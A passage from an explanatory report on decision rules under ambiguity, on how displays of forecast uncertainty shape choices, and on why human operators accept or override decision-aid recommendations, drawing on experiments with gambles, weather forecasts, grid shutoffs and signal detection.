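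Choices that affect several people are also ambiguous, because maximin can also mean protecting whoever ends up worst off. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 people could assign harm, measured in seconds, to one individual or spread a larger total over a group, and they spread it in 59 per cent of trials. They were deciding how to distribute harm, not responding to uncertainty. An operator who splits a convoy so that no single crew bears all the danger may have the same aim, and a researcher who recorded only the choice of route could mistake this for caution about the enemy.

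### Comparing the rules under ambiguity

The lotteries in Japan had known probabilities, which operators seldom have. Experiments on ambiguity usually follow Ellsberg and hide the contents of an urn, but participants may then suspect that someone has filled the urn to reduce their winnings. Avoiding the urn for that reason looks the same as ambiguity aversion. Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008), in *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity*, instead used a bingo blower, a glass-sided box in which a fan keeps coloured balls moving. People could see all the balls but could count them only when there were few. The blower held 10, 20 or 40 balls, always 20 per cent pink, 50 per cent blue and 30 per cent yellow.

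Each of 48 people made 162 choices between two bets. A bet paid £100, paid £10 or lost £10, depending on the colour of the ball drawn. At the end, one choice, picked at random, counted for real money, and the average payment was about £44.

Hey and colleagues then fitted twelve rules to each person separately. For maximin and other rules that name a choice directly, they assumed that the person followed the rule most of the time and otherwise picked at random. For rules that give each bet a score, they added a random error to the difference in scores. Since a rule with more adjustable numbers can fit almost anything, they compared the rules by the Bayesian information criterion:

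BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers in the rule, n is the number of choices, and L is the highest likelihood the rule can reach. The rule with the lowest value is preferred. With 162 choices, each extra adjustable number has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 2.5 to lower the value. For one participant, expected utility fitted better than maximin, with a log-likelihood of −30.3 against −37.6, but maximin had a slightly lower value because it needed only one adjustable number and expected utility needed four.

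Decision field theory and a version of prospect theory most often came out best. Decision field theory resembles expected utility but lets people make more errors when the outcomes of the two bets differ more. Expected utility, maxmin expected utility, maximin and maximax came out best less often, at about the same rate as one another. Based on the reported likelihoods for the full set of choices, maximin ranked first for five of the 48 people and maximax for another five. Two people followed maximax in all 162 choices. Strict worst-case planners therefore exist, but they were a small minority here and no more common than people who looked only at the best prize.

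Hurwicz's rule did much worse than maximin for most participants, although maximin is the same rule with a pessimism weight of 1. This happened because the researchers handled ties differently for the two rules. With only three prizes, two bets often had the same worst outcome. The fitted version of maximin then compared the next-worst prizes, whereas Hurwicz's rule chose at random whenever both the best and the worst prizes matched. The low score for Hurwicz's rule is therefore not evidence that people ignore the best outcome.

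Which rule did best also depended on how the rules were tested. When Hey and colleagues fitted the rules to the first 142 choices and used them to predict the other 20, the best-fitting rule also predicted best for only half of the participants. The economists later judged the rules mainly by their predictions across the whole group. By that standard, maxmin expected utility, its optimistic counterpart and a mixture of the two did best.

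Hey and Pace (2014), in *The Explanatory and Predictive Power of Non Two-Stage-Probability Models of Decision Making*, used the blower again with 129 people, who divided tokens between colours, which gives more information than a choice between two bets. The mixture of maxmin expected utility and its optimistic counterpart fitted significantly better than expected utility for 38 per cent of people, but it lost much of this advantage when predicting choices.

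More ambiguity changed the probabilities that best explained people's choices, but it did not make them switch to a different rule. In the less ambiguous version, the average estimates for pink, yellow and blue were 0.22, 0.32 and 0.46, close to the true 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In the more ambiguous version they were 0.24, 0.35 and 0.42, which are closer to equal. An operator who reacts to vague intelligence in this way will overestimate the chance of a rare heavy presence. If the operator moved the convoy's three probabilities about 60 per cent of the way to equality, the roads would seem almost equally good on average losses, and moving them a little further would favour the mountain.

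All these comparisons assume something about the shape of the utility function or about people's errors. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) avoided both assumptions in *Ever since Ellsberg*. They reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget 50 times between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. The participants knew that one account had a one-in-three chance of paying out, but not how the remaining two-thirds probability was divided between the other two. The prices of the accounts changed every time, which makes it possible to identify people whose choices, like the common answers to Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, fit no single set of probabilities.

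For each rule, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much a person's budgets would have to shrink for their choices to fit it. A score of 0.9 means the budgets would have to shrink by a tenth. They used this score partly because inconsistent choices can look like an attitude to ambiguity under earlier methods. Only 20 of the 154 people made choices perfectly consistent with any sensible utility function.

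Expected utility reached 0.9 for 28.6 per cent of people. It did about as well in a matching experiment where 168 other people knew all three probabilities, so ambiguity had not made choices less consistent with it. The researchers then tested a rule that gives extra weight to the worse of the two uncertain payments. This rule explained the choices of 42.9 per cent of people better than a model that treats the three accounts as equally likely, while that model did better for 44.8 per cent. In the rule, a weight of 0.5 is the same as expected utility, and a weight of 1 means that only the worse uncertain payment counts. The weight that fitted best was usually just above 0.5, so most people who disliked ambiguity disliked it mildly.

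One participant put nearly the same amount into every account in every round. This guarantees the same payment whatever happens, which is what maximin requires. Expected utility also fitted this person's choices, with a score of 0.965, because an extremely risk-averse person would do the same. The 50 choices could not separate the two rules because the probabilities never changed. A few rounds in which one account became very unlikely to pay would have been more informative.

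The weight on the worse payment is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a person's choices imply weights of one half on the worse uncertain payment, one third on the account with the known chance and one sixth on the better uncertain payment. Dembo and colleagues show that this person could regard every division of the unknown two thirds as possible and put three quarters of the weight on the worst division. Or the person could consider only chances between one sixth and one half for each uncertain account, and plan entirely for the worst division within those limits. The same ambiguity arises when an operator takes the mountain road after hearing that the chance of a heavy presence is 5 to 35 per cent. He may put three quarters of the weight on the worst figure in that range, or all of it on the worst figure in a narrower range of his own, such as 5 to 30 per cent. A researcher would have to ask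 him what range he believes to tell which he is doing.

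## How the display of uncertainty changes the choice

An operator who believes the chance of a heavy presence is 5 to 35 per cent has usually read those figures on a screen. A designer could have shown the same intelligence as one best estimate, a range, twenty separate estimates, or the worst estimate alone. Two displays that convey the same range should lead to the same choice if operators apply a fixed rule, but the choices may differ if the display partly shapes the rule they use.

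Researchers have compared ways of displaying uncertainty in experiments with students and people recruited online. The participants chose between options without a machine's recommendation, so the results don't cover decisions to override one.

### Several forecasts of one event

Suppose three weather services put the chance of frost tonight at 10, 15 and 25 per cent, and a farmer has no reason to trust one more than another. Protecting the animals costs $1,000. If the farmer does nothing and it freezes, the loss is $5,000. The expected loss from doing nothing is $5,000 times the chance of frost, so protection has the better expected value when that chance exceeds 20 per cent.

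The three forecasts average 16.7 per cent, which makes the expected loss from waiting $833. Protecting the animals costs $1,000, so a farmer who averages the forecasts waits. Under the worst forecast the expected loss is $1,250, so a farmer who follows maxmin expected utility protects them. A farmer who follows maximin protects them on any night when frost is possible, because a certain loss of $1,000 is smaller than a possible loss of $5,000.

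*More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) used these payoffs in three online experiments, with a task adapted from *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021). Participants managed a Red Cross budget and decided each night whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru. Each forecast was a curve showing, for every temperature, the chance of a night at least that cold. Participants found the chance of frost by reading the curve's height at the freezing point.

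On the first 18 nights, participants saw one forecast at a time, learned the actual weather afterward, and earned bonuses that depended on the results. On the next 12 nights, they saw forecasts from several agencies, all described as reliable in the instructions. These later choices did not affect anyone's pay, although the participants did not know this. Scoring them would have required the researchers to declare one way of combining forecasts correct.

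The single forecasts showed how likely frost had to be before a person sent blankets. From the later nights, Sarma and colleagues estimated how each person combined several forecasts, using a formula much like Hurwicz's:

combined chance = w × (highest forecast) + (1 − w) × (lowest forecast)

Here the pessimism weight, w, applies to the worst forecast, not the worst outcome. At w = 1 the person follows maxmin expected utility. With forecasts of 10, 15 and 25 per cent, the combined chance is 10 + 15w per cent, or 20 per cent when w is two thirds.

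Of the 156 participants in the first experiment, 80 saw seven evenly spread curves and 76 saw a probability box, which shows only the two outermost curves and the area between them. Some researchers had recommended the box because people who see every curve may take a cluster of similar curves as a sign that those forecasts are more likely. With evenly spread forecasts, the display made almost no difference. The average pessimism weight was 0.77 for the box and 0.74 for the separate curves, both well above 0.5, the weight for someone who goes by the middle of the range.

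Participants' descriptions of their strategies differed more between displays than their choices did. Thirty-two people who saw the box said they mainly used the coldest forecast, compared with 20 who saw the separate curves. Thirteen people with the box said they used an average, while 33 with the separate curves said they used an average or went with the majority. People may describe their strategy in terms of whatever the display makes easy to identify.

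The same participants were slow to act on a single forecast, sending blankets on average only once the chance of frost reached about 31 per cent. Someone who especially disliked large losses would have acted earlier than expected value requires, at about 4 per cent if harm grew with the square of the loss. The participants may have misjudged the break-even point. At least 23 people in the first two experiments said they had been cautious for the sake of the alpacas. One who claimed always to have made the "most conservative and safe choice" sent blankets only from about 40 per cent. Officers who tell an interviewer that they plan for the worst could be similarly mistaken about themselves.

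This reluctance to act counteracts pessimism about the forecasts. With a weight of 0.77 on the highest forecast, forecasts of 10, 15 and 25 per cent combine to 21.6 per cent. A person who acts at 20 per cent would act on that figure, but the average participant, who acted at 31 per cent, would have waited. With evenly spread forecasts, the participants' pessimism would have made up for their reluctance only if the highest and lowest forecasts were about 40 percentage points apart. A researcher who counted only how often people sent blankets could have missed the pessimism.

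### One forecast far from the rest

In their second experiment, Sarma and colleagues tested whether clusters matter. Each of 142 participants saw twenty curves, nineteen close together and one apart. Half the participants saw the cluster at the cold end and a warm outlier, and the other half saw the reverse. The outermost curves were the same as in the first experiment, so a probability box would have looked identical in every case.

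| What people saw | Participants | Estimated pessimism weight | Weight if people averaged everything shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability box | 76 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| Seven evenly spread forecasts | 80 | 0.74 | about 0.5 |
| Nineteen cold forecasts, one warm | 71 | 0.86 | about 0.8 |
| Nineteen warm forecasts, one cold | 71 | 0.36 | about 0.2 |

Participants mostly followed the cluster of forecasts. When the only cold forecast was an outlier, they gave it less than half the weight that the coldest forecast received in the first experiment. But all four estimates are higher than averaging would produce, so participants seem to have roughly averaged the forecasts and then adjusted towards the worst one.

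Ellsberg's milder rule, which mixes a best estimate with the worst figure in the range, describes this pattern fairly well. With the average forecast as the best estimate, the rule fits if the worst forecast gets an extra weight of about one half when the forecasts are evenly spread, but only about one fifth when it is an outlier among twenty. People therefore gave the outlier more weight than one forecast in twenty, but less extra weight than they gave the worst forecast in an evenly spread set.

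The 0.36 is an average over people who behaved very differently. The researchers estimate that about 39 per cent of those who saw the cold outlier gave it a weight below 0.2, close to ignoring it, and about 31 per cent gave it a weight above 0.5. People who saw the cold cluster agreed more, with 79 per cent giving it a weight above 0.8.

The weight an operator gives the worst estimate, 0.77 or 0.36, could decide the convoy's route. Suppose estimates of the chance of a heavy presence run from 5 to 35 per cent, and the operator wants to minimise average loss, which means taking the coast when the chance is below about 27 per cent. An operator who sees only the two ends of the range and gives the worst a weight of 0.77 acts on a chance of 28 per cent and takes the mountain road. An operator who sees nineteen estimates near 5 per cent and one at 35, and gives the worst a weight of 0.36, acts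 on a chance of 16 per cent and takes the coast. An observer might call the first operator a worst-case planner and the second a gambler, although they could be the same person using different screens.

Which display leads to the better answer is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the forecasts are independent. If nineteen agencies use the same satellite data and nearly the same model, their agreement is little more evidence than a single forecast, and the outlier may come from the only independent source. People who follow the cluster then trust it too much. If the agencies work independently, their agreement is meaningful evidence, and a probability box hides it.

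The third experiment, with 99 people, tested whether a wording mistake in the first had affected its results. The first experiment's instructions had called the agencies "equally reliable" for people who saw separate curves but only "reliable" for people who saw the box, and "equally reliable" might have encouraged averaging. When Sarma and colleagues compared the two wordings, the estimated weights differed by 0.002, though the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 0.13 in either direction.

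### Seeing an extreme forecast first

A display can also show forecasts one after another. If the worst case comes first, the operator's judgement might stay too close to that first figure, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Matzen, Stites and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making* (2024) with 192 people recruited online, who played operators of an electricity grid during a period of high fire danger.

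Participants decided in 34 situations whether to shut down a circuit in case the wind rose above 50 miles per hour. A wind that strong could blow down live lines and start a fire. Participants began each situation with one wind forecast and could ask for up to 19 more. In the basic version, the extra forecasts were free, a shutdown cost 2 cents, leaving the power on in a high wind cost 10 cents, and a correct decision earned 5 cents. If p is the chance of a high wind, shutting down is worth 5p − 2 cents on average and leaving the power on is worth 5(1 − p) − 10p, so shutting down is better when p exceeds 0.35.

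Each participant first saw either the highest forecast, the lowest, one near the middle, or a random one. When further forecasts were free, which one came first had no detectable effect on decisions. People typically looked at five or six forecasts, and at more when a quarter or half of the set crossed the danger line than when the answer was obvious.

The results changed when each extra forecast cost one cent and the other payments rose. Many people then decided after seeing a single forecast, and those who had started with the lowest one shut down the circuit significantly less often than the other groups. Some people in this group hardly ever bought another forecast, and they left the power on in 69 per cent of the cases where the wind turned out to be dangerous, compared with 34 per cent for the rest of the group. A second forecast would have shown them the opposite extreme for one cent,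 while leaving the power on in dangerous wind cost 25 cents.

This looks more like missing information than anchoring. An anchor should still influence people after they have seen other figures, but here the first forecast mattered only when people often stopped after seeing it. But the design gave anchoring little chance to appear, since anyone who looked at three forecasts in the fixed orders had already seen the highest, the lowest and the middle one. An aid that began with several bad forecasts in a row might have a stronger effect.

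The experiment also applies to displays that give only a worst-case value. Like a participant who stops after the highest forecast, an operator with such a display cannot tell whether the other forecasts agree with it. Matzen and colleagues found that people who had to pay, and who saw an extreme forecast first, distinguished less sharply between situations that called for a shutdown and those that did not. The clearest differences in the overall shutdown rate involved the group that began with the lowest forecast, so the evidence that a worst-case figure makes people too cautious is weaker than the evidence that a best-case figure makes them too bold.

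The participants with free forecasts did not behave like worst-case planners. In some situations exactly one of the twenty forecasts crossed the danger line, and in the fixed orders, anyone who looked at three forecasts had seen it. Yet people did not shut down the circuit significantly more often in these situations than when no forecast crossed the line. The instructions had told them to treat the share of forecasts above the line as the chance of a high wind, so discounting a lone forecast was correct here. Participants in Sarma's weather-agency study had no such instruction.

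Matzen and colleagues warn that online participants were surprisingly unwilling to spend a cent on information, and that grid operators would be very unlikely to let a small cost keep them from information they needed. They planned to repeat the task with operators.

### Ranges on two routes

Operators more often see a range attached to each option than a set of curves. Rydmark, Kuylenstierna and Tehler (2020), in *Communicating uncertainty in risk descriptions*, gave 106 Swedish university students a military decision of this kind. Most studied political science, and 32 were in their first semester of officer training. Each student commanded an escort for a transport of food and medicine to about 100,000 people in distress. There were two roads. An attack on either would not stop the transport, but the delays and lost supplies would kill 1,000 people. Analysts had estimated the chance of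 attack on each road:

| | Best estimate | Range | Expected deaths at best estimate | At midpoint of range | At top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 50% | 40–70% | 500 | 550 | 700 |
| Route 2 | 60% | 45–65% | 600 | 550 | 650 |

Thirty-seven of the 106 students (35 per cent) said they would take route 2 if no more information were coming, and 32 of them cited its narrower range. Another 14 students chose route 1 because its range reached down to 40 per cent. At least 46 students therefore used the ranges, some pessimistically and others optimistically.

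The choice of route 2 is not evidence for maximin, which ranks the two routes equally because the worst outcome on each is 1,000 deaths. The ranges also have the same midpoint, so a student who ignored the best estimates and used the midpoints would be indifferent between the routes. Maxmin expected utility favours route 2, because 650 expected deaths are fewer than 700. Under Ellsberg's rule, a student would choose route 2 only if their confidence in the best estimates was below one third.

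But a student who cites a narrower range may dislike wide ranges, without comparing 65 per cent with 70. The experiment cannot separate these two motives because the narrower range also had the lower maximum. If route 1 had a range of 30 to 60 per cent and route 2 a range of 61 to 64, someone who disliked wide ranges would take route 2, while someone who followed maxmin expected utility would take route 1. To test maximin itself, the researchers would have had to make an attack on one route deadlier than an attack on the other.

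### Waiting for better figures

Before choosing a road, the students in the escort experiment said how many hours they would wait for more intelligence. Twenty people in the region would die in each hour of delay. Even so, 49 per cent chose to wait.

Rydmark and colleagues calculated that waiting five hours or more made no sense. Without further information, the best choice was route 1, with 500 expected deaths. At best, waiting would reveal that route 1's risk was 40 per cent, which would mean 400 expected deaths. But five hours of waiting would add 100 expected deaths, cancelling the gain. Of the 52 students who waited, 34 were prepared to wait at least five hours, and 22 of those at least ten.

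A stricter calculation gives a shorter limit on the wait. Suppose route 1's true risk is 40 per cent with probability two thirds and 70 per cent with probability one third, which averages 50 per cent. The commander would change the decision only on learning that the risk is 70 per cent. The transport would then take route 2, with 600 expected deaths instead of 700, so the information saves 100 people one time in three, or about 33 on average. That would justify a wait of up to an hour and 40 minutes.

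In both calculations, the intelligence provides only better probabilities. But the scenario said it was meant to uncover the armed groups' real priorities, and a student might have hoped to learn whether an attack would come. If the risks were exactly 50 and 60 per cent and independent, both roads would face an attack 30 per cent of the time. A commander who knew which roads were safe would lose 300 people on average instead of 500, and would be justified in waiting up to ten hours for certain news. Some students who chose longer waits may therefore have been optimistic about the intelligence rather than careless about lives.

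This possibility also weakens the claim that ranges cause delay. No group of students saw the figures 50 and 60 per cent without ranges, because the researchers found it hard to imagine anyone waiting if the probabilities were certain. But even when the probability is exact, people don't know whether the attack will happen. The experiment shows that many people who see ranges will wait even when waiting has a serious downside, but they might have waited just as often without the ranges.

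Waiting does not fit planning against the worst probabilities either. In the worst case, the intelligence shows risks of 70 and 65 per cent, the transport takes route 2 as it would have without the wait, and the deaths during the wait bring no benefit. Few students seem to have reasoned about the value of the intelligence. Of the 30 who explained the length of their wait, almost all related it to the 1,000 deaths that an attack would cause. They appear to have asked what delay was reasonable compared with the worst outcome, but not how likely the intelligence was to prevent that outcome.

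Those who decided immediately had mostly concluded that more intelligence would not be worth obtaining. Only three of them clearly said they preferred a gamble to a certain loss, although a well-known finding in psychology is that people take risks to avoid certain losses.

Rydmark and colleagues planned two further studies, one with wider ranges and one with people who face such decisions at work. The second matters more for operators, because professionals may know better than students when to stop waiting, or may have learned to expect more from intelligence. Tehler's (2023) overview of research at Lund University, *Forskning vid Avdelningen för riskhantering och samhällssäkerhet*, lists the original study but neither follow-up. The overview is selective, so it does not show that the follow-ups were abandoned.

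### Reading by option or by attribute

The layout of a display can affect a choice even when the figures stay the same. An aid could show all the figures for the coastal road and then all those for the mountain road, or it could show the probabilities for both roads and then the losses for both. The first layout makes it easy to work out an average loss for each road, while the second makes it easy to compare the roads on probability or loss alone.

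Liu, Wei and Li (2021), in *Influence of the Manner of Information Presentation on Risky Choice*, compared two layouts for presenting pairs of simple gambles, each offering a stated chance of one prize and otherwise nothing. Students could press either of two keys, as often as they liked, to reveal part of the information. In one task, each key revealed a whole gamble. In the other, one key revealed both probabilities and the other revealed both prizes. Every student did both tasks with the same 60 pairs of gambles, at least three days apart.

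Two experiments compared expected value with maximax, which picks the gamble with the highest possible payoff, however unlikely. Between a 90 per cent chance of 40 yuan and a 30 per cent chance of 80 yuan, expected value favours the first, at 36 yuan against 24, and maximax favours the second. In the first experiment, with 45 students, the two rules agreed on some pairs. The second, with 50 students, used only pairs on which the rules disagreed, which makes it the better test.

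In both experiments, students chose the gamble with the higher expected value more often when they saw one whole gamble at a time, by about seven percentage points in the second experiment. They also took longer with this layout, averaging 4.3 seconds compared with 3.9. Eye tracking confirmed that they mostly looked back and forth within a gamble with this layout and between gambles with the other.

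The effect was reliable but small. Students made the same choice under both layouts in 82 per cent of cases. Expected value described the choices of 98 per cent of students better than maximax did when they saw whole gambles, and of 88 per cent when they saw probabilities and prizes separately. The layout therefore changed some choices, but most students kept the same rule. The arithmetic was easy, with only two multiplications for each pair. An operator comparing five plans under six conditions might depend more on the layout, but the experiment did not test that.

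Liu and colleagues did not test worst-case planning, because the worst result of every gamble was to win nothing. If the effect extends to losses, a screen that puts "12 trucks" beside "5 trucks" under a "heavy presence" heading would encourage operators to compare worst cases. Showing each road's losses together with their probabilities would encourage them to compare averages. The study also did not include the display most operators have, which shows all the figures at once. It therefore cannot show whether seeing whole gambles made students better at averaging or seeing separate attributes made them worse.

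### Effects that appear in more than one task

The most broadly supported finding is that people lean towards the worst forecast. Sarma and colleagues found this with two displays and compared it with an experiment by Lace Padilla and others, in which people who saw several COVID-19 forecasts together predicted a trend that was, on average, roughly between the middle forecast and the worst one. In the earlier alpaca study, Padilla, Powell and colleagues found that people became more conservative when the forecaster expressed low confidence and when the forecast was more spread out.

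*Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* reviews research in which people saw an estimate of a risk with its upper and lower limits. Johnson and Slovic found that people considered the upper limit the most reliable figure, and a study by Viscusi supported this. Other results in the review were mixed. Showing a range won't make people more cautious if they ignore it, and one group of researchers found that lay people largely ignored or misunderstood such ranges.

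People may also see a range as narrower than it is. In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, people who read experts' climate projections later overestimated the lowest value and underestimated the highest. When the experts both disagreed and gave imprecise figures, the median judged range was about a third narrower than the real one. If an operator remembers "5 to 35 per cent" as "10 to 30" and gives the worst figure a weight of 0.77, the combined chance falls from 28 to 25 per cent, and the convoy takes the coast instead of the mountain. A researcher who assumed that the operator used the printed range would underestimate the weight, at about 0.68.

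Participants discounted a lone outlying forecast in both the blanket task and the power-shutoff task, but only the blanket task measured how much weight they still gave it. The evidence for the first forecast's influence comes only from the power-shutoff task, where the effect depended on a charge of one cent. The layout effect appeared in two experiments, but both used the same method and the same kind of gamble. The long waits were observed in a single scenario without a comparison group.

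Extra information about uncertainty can also help people decide. Rydmark and colleagues cite three experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc on precautions against bad weather, in which this information improved decisions overall and increased trust in the forecast. Participants had fixed information, so they could not wait for a better forecast before deciding.

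## Why operators accept or override a recommendation

The students in the escort experiment chose between two roads without a recommendation, whereas an operator with a decision aid must judge an option the aid has already picked.

Suppose a decision aid reports that a chemical plant is safe to keep running, and 3 per cent of such reports are wrong. Running the plant with an undetected fault leads to a loss of 100 units, and shutting it down leads to a loss of 5 whether or not there is a fault. An operator who accepts the report loses 3 units on average (0.03 × 100), which is less than the 5 lost by shutting down. An operator who goes by expected value therefore accepts these reports as long as fewer than 5 per cent of them are wrong.

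A strict maximin operator compares a possible loss of 100 with a certain loss of 5 and shuts the plant down, and would do so even if only one report in a million were wrong. This operator also shuts the plant down when the aid reports a fault, so the aid never affects the decision.

### Telling caution from distrust

An operator who overrides the aid at a stated error rate of 3 per cent may not believe the figure. Varying the error rate and the cost of a shutdown helps to distinguish this explanation from the others. In the table, a missed fault always costs 100.

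| Operator | 3% wrong, shutdown costs 5 | 1% wrong, shutdown costs 5 | 0.1% wrong, shutdown costs 5 | 3% wrong, shutdown costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, believes the stated rate | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Expected value, thinks the aid errs three times as often | Override | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Expected utility, harm growing with the square of the cost | Override | Override | Accept | Override |
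| Maximin | Override | Override | Override | Override |

Extreme distrust can still look like a strong dislike of large losses. An operator who goes by expected value but thinks the aid errs ten times as often as stated gives the same four answers as the operator in the third row. A researcher could tell them apart by raising the cost of a shutdown until each accepts the report. At a stated error rate of 1 per cent, both accept it when a shutdown costs 10. At 4 per cent, the distrustful operator accepts it at 40 and the operator who dislikes large losses at 20. Asking them how often they think the aid is wrong would be quicker, if they answer accurately.

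Ambiguity about the aid's accuracy has a similar effect to distrust. An operator who follows maxmin expected utility and thinks the true error rate lies between 1 and 8 per cent will choose a shutdown, because the expected loss at 8 per cent is 8 units. Further testing that narrows the range to between 2 and 4 per cent would persuade this operator to accept the report, but not a maximin operator.

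Many operators can also check before they decide. Suppose an inspection costs 2 and always finds a fault if there is one. Inspecting costs 2.15 on average, including the occasional shutdown, which is better than accepting the report or shutting down immediately. Inspecting is still the best choice for an operator who thinks the aid is wrong 9 per cent of the time, although the average cost rises to 2.45. A strict maximin operator refuses to inspect, because an inspection followed by a shutdown would cost 7, while shutting down immediately costs 5. Few real operators would reason this way, but offering an inspection is a useful test of whether they do.

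Whether to accept an aid's advice depends on how common faults are as well as on the aid's overall accuracy. Suppose an aid classifies 90 per cent of faulty plants and 90 per cent of sound plants correctly. If one plant in ten has a fault, only 1.2 per cent of the aid's "safe" reports are wrong, and an operator who reasons by expected outcomes accepts them. If half the plants have faults, 10 per cent of those reports are wrong, and the same operator overrides them.

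### Combining the advice with other evidence

An operator usually has some independent evidence, such as a pressure gauge. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes how to combine it with the aid's report. The operator asks how many times likelier the gauge reading would be in a faulty plant than in a sound one, and shuts the plant down if the answer exceeds a threshold. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the threshold that minimises the average cost:

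threshold = (1 − P) / P × U

P is the probability of a fault given the aid's report. U is the extra cost of shutting down a sound plant divided by the extra cost of running a faulty one. Shutting down a sound plant costs 5 more than running it, and running a faulty plant costs 95 more than shutting it down, so U is 5/95, or about 0.053.

After a "safe" report, P is 0.03 and the threshold is about 1.7, so an expected-value operator overrides the report if the gauge reading is more than about 1.7 times as likely in a faulty plant as in a sound one. If the aid's "fault" reports are right 40 per cent of the time, the threshold after one is about 0.08, and the operator keeps the plant running only if the reading is more than about 13 times as likely in a sound plant as in a faulty one. An override may therefore show only that the gauge reading was strong enough evidence against the report.

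Researchers can also use the two thresholds to distinguish caution from distrust. In this example, the threshold after a "safe" report is about 22 times the threshold after a "fault" report. If a missed fault cost 1,000 instead of 100, both thresholds would fall to about a tenth of their values, but their ratio would stay the same. Meyer and Kuchar explain that the best ratio depends only on how informative the aid is, not on the costs or the operator's own ability. An operator who especially fears a missed fault lowers both thresholds and keeps the ratio, while one who distrusts the aid brings the ratio closer to 1. A strict maximin operator sets both thresholds at zero and shuts the plant down whatever the gauge shows.

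Operators who fear missing a fault should also resist an all-clear more than a warning. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) simulates medical experts for whom missing a disease is the worse error. When the advice contradicts their own judgment, they are more willing to accept it if it says the patient has the disease than if it says the patient is healthy. This pattern is an assumption of the simulation, not backed here by an experiment on real doctors, but it suggests a way to distinguish fear of missing a disease from general distrust of the aid, which would make a doctor resist both kinds of advice.

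In practice, people tend to move their thresholds too little. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments on industrial inspection, dental images and military target detection in which people adjusted too little for the consequences of errors and for how common the signal was. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the usual symbol for the threshold. When missing a signal has severe consequences, it makes people less cautious than expected value requires, the opposite of what the worst-case view predicts. People also adjust too little for the quality of an aid, giving too little weight to good aids and some weight to aids whose output is unrelated to the truth.

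### People with a 93 per cent reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how well people combine an aid's judgement with their own. In three experiments, 113 adults recruited at an Australian university sorted pictures made of blue and orange dots by their main colour, which filled only about 52 per cent of each picture. In some blocks of trials, an aid gave its answer before the picture appeared. Participants were told that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time and that they were free to disagree with it.

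Participants were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the aid, averaged over the two colours. They would have done better still by accepting every recommendation.

Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with seven benchmarks. They used a standard measure of sensitivity, the ability to tell the two colours apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of orange pictures that a person calls orange, F is the proportion of blue pictures that the person calls orange, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the aid's d′ was 3. The table shows how far each benchmark was above or below participants' actual sensitivity, over all three experiments:

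| Benchmark | How the person would decide | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sources of evidence, giving the better one more weight | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sources equally | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Moves the threshold as far as the aid's accuracy justifies | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "blue" only if person and aid both judge it blue | 0.46 |
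| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever is more accurate | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid on a random 93 per cent of trials | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Tosses a coin whenever person and aid disagree | −0.27 |

Participants probably weren't using probability matching, although it came closest to their results. Following the aid 93 per cent of the time would have made them lean much further towards its answers than they did. Two other accounts fitted the data about equally well. In one, people move their thresholds in the right direction but only about half as far as they should. In the other, each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, and this share ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the person. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first account because they think it unlikely that people would have no common tendency.

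A worst-case rule cannot explain why participants underused the aid, because calling an orange picture blue was no worse than calling a blue one orange. In the third experiment, either mistake lost five points and either correct answer earned five, so the two answers were equal under maximin. People therefore override a good aid too often even when neither answer is more cautious. A researcher who finds frequent overrides at a real plant would have to account for this tendency before attributing them to fear of an accident.

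Using an aid selectively can be worse than ignoring it. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, describe an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time and a user who, working alone, is right 60 per cent of the time. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, without being able to tell good advice from bad. After rejecting one, the user has less time left to decide and is right only 40 per cent of the time. Together they get 55 per cent of decisions right, compared with 60 per cent for the user alone. If the user accepts 70 per cent of the good advice and 30 per cent of the bad, the figure rises to 66 per cent, still below the 70 per cent from accepting everything.

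A user and an aid together can be more accurate than either alone if the user is good at spotting the aid's errors. With an aid that is right 55 per cent of the time, a user who accepts nine tenths of its good advice and one tenth of its bad advice is right 68 per cent of the time. A user who can't spot the errors does best by always following either the aid or their own judgement, whichever is more accurate. An operator who never follows an aid may therefore have concluded that it is less accurate than their own judgement, and is not necessarily planning for the worst case.

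Some people drift towards such all-or-nothing habits. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 university students steer a simulated drone while searching photographs for threats. The students could see only one of the two tasks at a time. An aid announced "danger" or "safe", and its alarms were right 70 per cent of the time and its all-clears 84 per cent. In the first quarter of the session, 8 students nearly always trusted an all-clear without looking at the photographs. By the last quarter, 20 did. The students were more evenly split on alarms. About 15 nearly always reported a threat without checking, and about as many hardly ever did so.

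The group averages rose towards the aid's actual accuracy, which looked like probability matching, but most individuals were at one extreme or the other. The same could be true of the people who sorted dots. The students who stopped checking also had a good reason, because they lost steering points when they spent time on the photographs. Steering scores rose during the session, while scores for detecting threats stayed about the same.

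### Explanations and stated confidence

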